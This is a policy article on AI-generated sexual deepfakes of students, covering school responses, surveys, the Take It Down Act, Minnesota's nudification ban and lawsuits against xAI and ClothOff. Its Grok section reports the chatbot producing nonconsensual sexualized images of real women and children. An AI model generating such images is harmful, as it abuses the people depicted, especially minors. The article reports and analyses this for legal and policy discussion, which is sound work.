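At Issaquah High School, near Seattle, students used a web app they had found on TikTok to turn Instagram photos of around seven underage classmates into nudes. They posted some of the images on Snapchat and showed others at the lunch table. Administrators did not report the incident to the police, who regarded the students' actions as a possible sex crime against children. According to 404 Media's *What Was She Supposed to Report?*, the staff member the school put in charge of its investigation was herself a victim of an AI-generated nude. The district said it had notified Child Protective Services out of caution, and that its lawyers saw no duty to report fake images to the police. The police eventually decided not to press charges.

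At Lancaster Country Day, a private school in Pennsylvania, parents accused the administration in a lawsuit of failing to report deepfakes of students when it first heard about them in late 2023. One mother said her 14-year-old found fakes of herself circulating the following summer. Investigators eventually found 347 images and videos of 60 victims, all but one of them under 18, according to Fortune's *AI porn scandal targeting underage girls rocks Pennsylvania school* (2025). An earlier call to the police might have spared some of those girls.

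The school's leaders stepped aside, but prosecutors declined to charge the school because of what they called a loophole in the reporting law. In November 2025, the state Senate unanimously passed a bill to close the loophole by making AI-generated explicit images of minors reportable as child abuse. The bill was pending in the House in February 2026.

Radnor, a public school outside Philadelphia, did report its case to the authorities. In December 2025, five freshman girls heard that a classmate had made sexual videos of them. He had spent $250 on an app from Apple's App Store, according to 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart*. The district says it contacted the police and child welfare authorities the same day it spoke with families. Even so, parents say the school failed badly. One said that a male assistant principal interviewed her daughter alone, and another said that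 the principal told her daughter it was the boys' word against hers.

In January the district told the community that a student had used an app to make photos "move and dance," and that the police had seen no evidence of anything inappropriate. A week later the police announced a harassment charge. The district replied that the police had helped write its message and that nobody had ever found the videos. Parents said the boy admitted only to making videos of the girls dancing in bikinis, and they did not believe him.

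Parents also wanted the district to open a Title IX investigation itself. The district told them to file their own complaints and kept saying that the conduct had happened off campus. The 2020 rules partly supported both answers, but they also allowed the district's Title IX coordinator to sign a complaint without waiting for the families.

A Louisiana school punished a girl targeted with fake nudes before any boy had been charged. The 13-year-old, from Lafourche Parish, attacked a boy after hearing that the images were circulating, and the district moved to expel her for 89 school days. Fortune (2025) reported that the first charge against a boy came three weeks after the fight, on the day of her disciplinary hearing. The district's cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018.

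### Surveys of schools

These are the cases that reached the news. In the summer of 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, surveyed 1,316 high school students, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents. *Surfacing Tech-Powered Sexual Harassment in K-12 Schools* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) reports that about 15% of the students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in the past year. The share of students who were victims may be different, since hundreds of students can hear about one picture. Pfefferkorn concluded from her interviews that such incidents did not yet seem overwhelmingly common.

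According to K-12 Dive's account of the results, 71% of teachers said their school had referred students caught sharing sexual deepfakes to the police, expelled them or suspended them for more than three days. Westfield's reported suspension of a day or two was unusually lenient by that measure, and Beverly Hills was closer to the norm. Only 36% of teachers said their school had a fair process that supported victims, and 5% said it had provided resources for getting the images taken down.

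Franks opposes jail for offenders, but she does not seem to have said where they should go to school. In Banerji's *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (2026), an Illinois principal describes "reentry meetings" at which suspended students and those they hurt speak to each other before sharing a classroom again. Some victims may want that, but the Council Rock families wanted the boys gone, and according to their lawyer, the district transferred the boys only after receiving formal demand letters.

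According to EdCal's *Survey* (2025), Illinois passed a law in 2025 directing all schools to cover deepfakes in their cyberbullying rules, and CDT has written a model policy for districts. Kristin Woelfel of CDT argued that such rules should also tell students whom to report to, because how the first adult a victim tells reacts can affect the victim's recovery.

Many of those adults are still unprepared. In September 2024, more than half of over 1,100 educators told Education Week (2024) that they were somewhat or very concerned about students making deepfakes of classmates or staff. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reports that a November 2026 survey by the same publication found many educators were not well versed in the risk.

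## What the law should demand of toolmakers and platforms

A boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate depends on the company that builds the app, and usually on others that advertise it, distribute it, take his money and host the picture. Franks told the Associated Press in 2023 that the country needed a federal law that would also penalize those who profit from such apps. Two years later she told The 19th that app stores could delist the apps, and that revising Section 230, the federal provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, could push companies to prevent the abuse.

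Congress has since done part of this with the Take It Down Act, but it has no penalty aimed at building or selling a nudify app.

### The crime

The Act makes it a crime to use an online service to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. A fake counts if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real image. If the person is under 18, prosecutors need not prove lack of consent, but they must show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone sexually. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor.

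The Act's definition of an intimate image fills a gap in federal CSAM law. It includes a bare female breast and doesn't require a lascivious pose, so it covers a topless fake made from a prom photo. But making the image is not an offense until someone publishes it, and the Act doesn't define "publish." A defense lawyer could argue that sending a picture to six friends on Snapchat is not publishing.

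Franks welcomes the criminal provision, which she told Nixon Peabody CCRI had been advocating since 2013, but she objects to an exception for people who publish intimate images of themselves. She said the exception was meant to avoid criminalizing teenagers who share selfies. But the wording doesn't require the person to be alone in the picture. Suppose a boy makes a fake video of himself having sex with a classmate, or pastes himself into the corner of her fake nude, and then posts it. He could claim the exception because he appears in the image. Franks said that nobody should have "a blank check" to distribute images for that reason.

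A prosecutor would answer that the picture is still an image of the girl, and that the exception covers only the boy's image of himself. A judge might well agree, because the other reading would defeat much of the law's purpose. The boy could also face charges under the CSAM statutes. The ambiguity may matter more for real images of adults, since a recording that a former partner posts often shows both people.

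### The 48-hour rule

Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a way for victims to request removal. The victim, or someone acting for her, has to identify the image, help the platform find it, and state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule.

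It would have done little for the girls in Westfield, who had not seen the pictures and did not know who had copies. It helps more when a fake is on a public page and the victim can point to it.

Franks is much more critical of this part of the Act. She said it requires no evidence that the complainant is the person in the picture and has no safeguards against bad-faith complaints. She compared it unfavorably with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets people contest the removal of their posts and sue over knowingly false claims. The libertarian Cato Institute made the same comparison, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. NAAG also notes that the Act protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful posts, which encourages them to delete posts before checking them. Franks thinks most platforms can't meet the deadline and will adopt overly restrictive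 policies or apply the rule arbitrarily.

Before the bill became law, CCRI warned that the removal provision was "highly susceptible to misuse" and would probably be counterproductive for victims, Gizmodo reported. For example, false complaints could bury the real ones.

Civil liberties groups go further. In a letter to the Senate quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Authors Guild, the Center for Democracy and Technology and others called the Act's removal mechanism "likely unconstitutional." The criminal part of the Act has exceptions for consensual commercial pornography and for matters of public concern, but the removal part has neither. Someone could therefore use a complaint to take down legal pornography or a newsworthy photo, and the platform would have little reason to resist.

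That is a serious objection to the rule as a whole, but it is much weaker for a realistic nude of a 14-year-old, which hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to post. Congress wrote one rule for everyone, when it could have written a stricter rule for images of minors and a more careful one for images of adults.

Franks also criticizes the definition of a "covered platform." She said it reaches only sites with user-generated content, so it misses revenge porn and deepfake sites whose operators choose the material, while exposing a site like Wikipedia to bad-faith complaints that could cripple it. The enacted text seems to address her first objection, because it also covers services that regularly publish or curate nonconsensual intimate images as part of their business. A nudify app is a harder case, because if it only returns the picture to the user who ordered it, the victim has no post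 to report.

Enforcement has been light so far. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the rule took effect, Newsroom America reported on May 20. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims where to complain if a platform had not acted within 48 hours. The agency does not appear to have announced any lawsuits or fines under the rule, so there is little evidence yet on whether platforms can meet the deadline or how many lawful posts they are deleting.

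CCRI had also worried about selective enforcement. In a statement quoted in *Why a new anti-revenge porn law has free speech experts alarmed*, it said the FTC's chair had promised to use the agency's power to punish platforms on ideological grounds. The same discretion would let the FTC go easy on a company with friends in government, a possibility that came up in January 2026.

### Grok and Section 230

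On December 29, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched an image-editing feature for its chatbot Grok, according to PPC Land (2026). It let users of the social network X alter photos other people had posted, without their permission. *Grok is undressing children*, an article in The Verge (Field, 2026), reported that Grok put real women in lingerie and small children in bikinis. One estimate put the rate at about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute. One user reported seeing pictures that appeared to depict sexual abuse of minors. Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, and reacted to the wider topic with laughing emojis.

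Franks told Field that US law on these images is "pretty murky." She could not tell whether they crossed the line into nudity and sexual situations. An image of a child in a bikini may fall outside both the CSAM statutes and the Take It Down Act, even if its maker plainly meant to sexualize her. Experts told Field that the images with apparent semen could violate both. Franks suspected that users were generating far worse images than the news had reported.

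She also asked whether xAI itself had committed a crime "by virtue of creating these images." Section 230 would probably not be much of an obstacle to prosecution. It has never protected companies from federal criminal charges, and it covers only content that someone else provides. That arguably excludes pictures generated by xAI's own model, unlike photos that users upload to X. The distinction would also matter in civil suits, where companies normally rely on Section 230, so the revision Franks wants may be more important for the platforms that spread fakes than for the companies whose tools make them.

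The harder problem for a prosecutor is proving what the company knew and intended. John Langford, who teaches at Yale Law School, told Field that holding Grok or xAI liable raised "really hard questions," since nearly all the criminal statutes require the offender to have known that posting the content would cause harm. A chatbot doesn't have intentions that a court would recognize, so prosecutors would need evidence about the people who ran it, some of which might come from Musk's posts. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, called company liability "uncharted territory."

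Grok was a good test of the theory because it posted its images publicly on a network owned by the same company. With an ordinary nudify app, the company makes the image and a teenager publishes it, so the federal crime fits the teenager much better than the company.

The 48-hour rule had not yet taken effect in January, and the FTC, which would enforce it, was part of an administration close to Musk. The Amsterdam District Court acted sooner, ordering X and Grok on March 26 to stop generating nonconsensual sexualized images and child pornographic material in the Netherlands. A victim support organization and Offlimits, a center on online sexual abuse, had brought the case. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, called the order the first binding injunction of its kind by a European court. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for each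 day it disobeys, up to €10 million.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's law, which took effect on August 1, 2026, targets the tools themselves. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Companies can face a civil penalty of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously and only one House member did not support it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

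The Minnesota law is close to the penalty for toolmakers that Franks called for in 2023. Such a law applies even if the company did not mean to humiliate anyone and the boy who used the tool never shared the picture. But Franks does not appear to have commented publicly on the Minnesota law, and her criticism of the Take It Down Act shows that she can support a law's aim and still object to how legislators wrote it.

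xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban was an overbroad restriction on speech based on its content. The US Justice Department backed the company, as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, reported. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, replied in MPR News' *Despite lawsuit, Minnesota's nudification law is in effect* that the Constitution gives nobody a right to "falsely exploit somebody's image" by undressing them.

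Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, makes the best case for xAI's position. He says that people should shun nudify apps and those who use them, but that Minnesota's law is "pretty clearly unconstitutional." He compares it with the state's older law against sharing real intimate images, which the state supreme court upheld in 2020. The court refused to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech, so it applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The older law survived because it was narrow. It covered only people who intentionally shared a private image without consent, when they knew or should have known that the person in it expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, science and matters of public interest.

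The new ban depends on what the picture shows, so it would apparently apply to an artist who makes a nude from a willing model's photo as well as to a boy who uses a classmate's prom picture. The penalty's size makes this worse, because a company that risks $500,000 each time a filter fails has good reason to switch off image editing altogether. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

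Masnick thinks that a law aimed narrowly at AI-generated CSAM might have survived. Such a law would cover the school cases on paper, but a tool that undresses anyone will also undress a 14-year-old, and its maker would have to guess her age from a photo. A ban limited to images made without consent has a similar problem, because the app's only information about consent comes from the user. These problems are the main argument for a broad ban. It's a decent argument, but the state would still have to show that no narrower rule could work.

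The courts have not ruled on that argument. On September 4, US District Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after its passage to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional challenge. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. Appeals courts normally consider a party's chance of winning before granting such an order, so the judges may have seen some merit in xAI's claim, but that is a guess.

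xAI says that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people, and it has begun suing users who, it alleges, evade them, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. That puts the blame where Musk put it in January, on the person typing the request.

### The suit against ClothOff

Smaller operators may not show up in court. In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the company behind the app ClothOff. She says a classmate used it in 2023 to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a nude. Her lawyers are Shane Vogt, who had already sued the classmate on her behalf, and a Yale Law School clinic where Langford works. Francesca Mani told New Jersey 101.5 that her family is not involved in the lawsuit.

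The suit asks the court to shut ClothOff down and make its owners delete all the images. Vogt told Indicator that the legal grounds include product liability. This approach is promising because it treats the app as a defective or dangerous product that a company sold, and the girl would not have to prove that anyone in the company had heard of her.

ClothOff told Fox News in a statement that it is "technically impossible" to make CSAM with its service and that it blocks images of minors and of people who have not consented. It compared the criticism to the early reaction to Photoshop. The complaint contradicts this, attributing fake nudes of 21 girls aged 11 to 17 in Spain to ClothOff. The company doesn't explain how it could know whether a person in an uploaded photo had consented.

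The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the two people accused in the suit of running the app, Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, are from Minsk, Belarus. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake porn* reported that just finding the defendants had been hard. No ruling in the case appears to be public. Even if the girl wins, she will need someone with power over the company's money or servers to enforce the judgment.

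San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu has made more progress with a suit against the operators of a group of nudify sites. He told Indicator that his office had served eight defendants, settled with two, and expected to win by default against at least three others. Eleven of the sites had shut down in California.

### App stores and payment companies

Franks's suggestion about app stores is appealing in practice because Apple, Google, Visa and Mastercard are easier to find than a developer in Minsk. Both major stores have removed ClothOff, according to TechCrunch, but people can still reach it on the web and through a bot on the messaging service Telegram. Still, having to look for a Telegram bot is some obstacle for a 13-year-old, and the Radnor boy reportedly got his app from Apple's store.

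Apple and Google also take a share of what users spend on nudify apps. In July 2026, San Francisco told both companies to remove the apps, and an official estimated that the companies had probably made millions in fees, according to Ars Technica's *San Francisco orders Apple, Google to remove nudify apps from app stores* (2026). If that estimate is right, a law against profiting from the apps, as Franks proposed in 2023, could apply to both companies.

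Payment companies have had the most visible effect. After Visa, Mastercard and Discover stopped handling payments for Pornhub over nonconsensual videos, the site deleted nearly 80% of its content. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, banned models designed to imitate real people after payment processors refused to work with it. The First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so neither step had to survive a lawsuit like xAI's. But Pornhub deleted everything it could not verify, which must have included many legal videos, and the people who had posted them could not appeal to a court.
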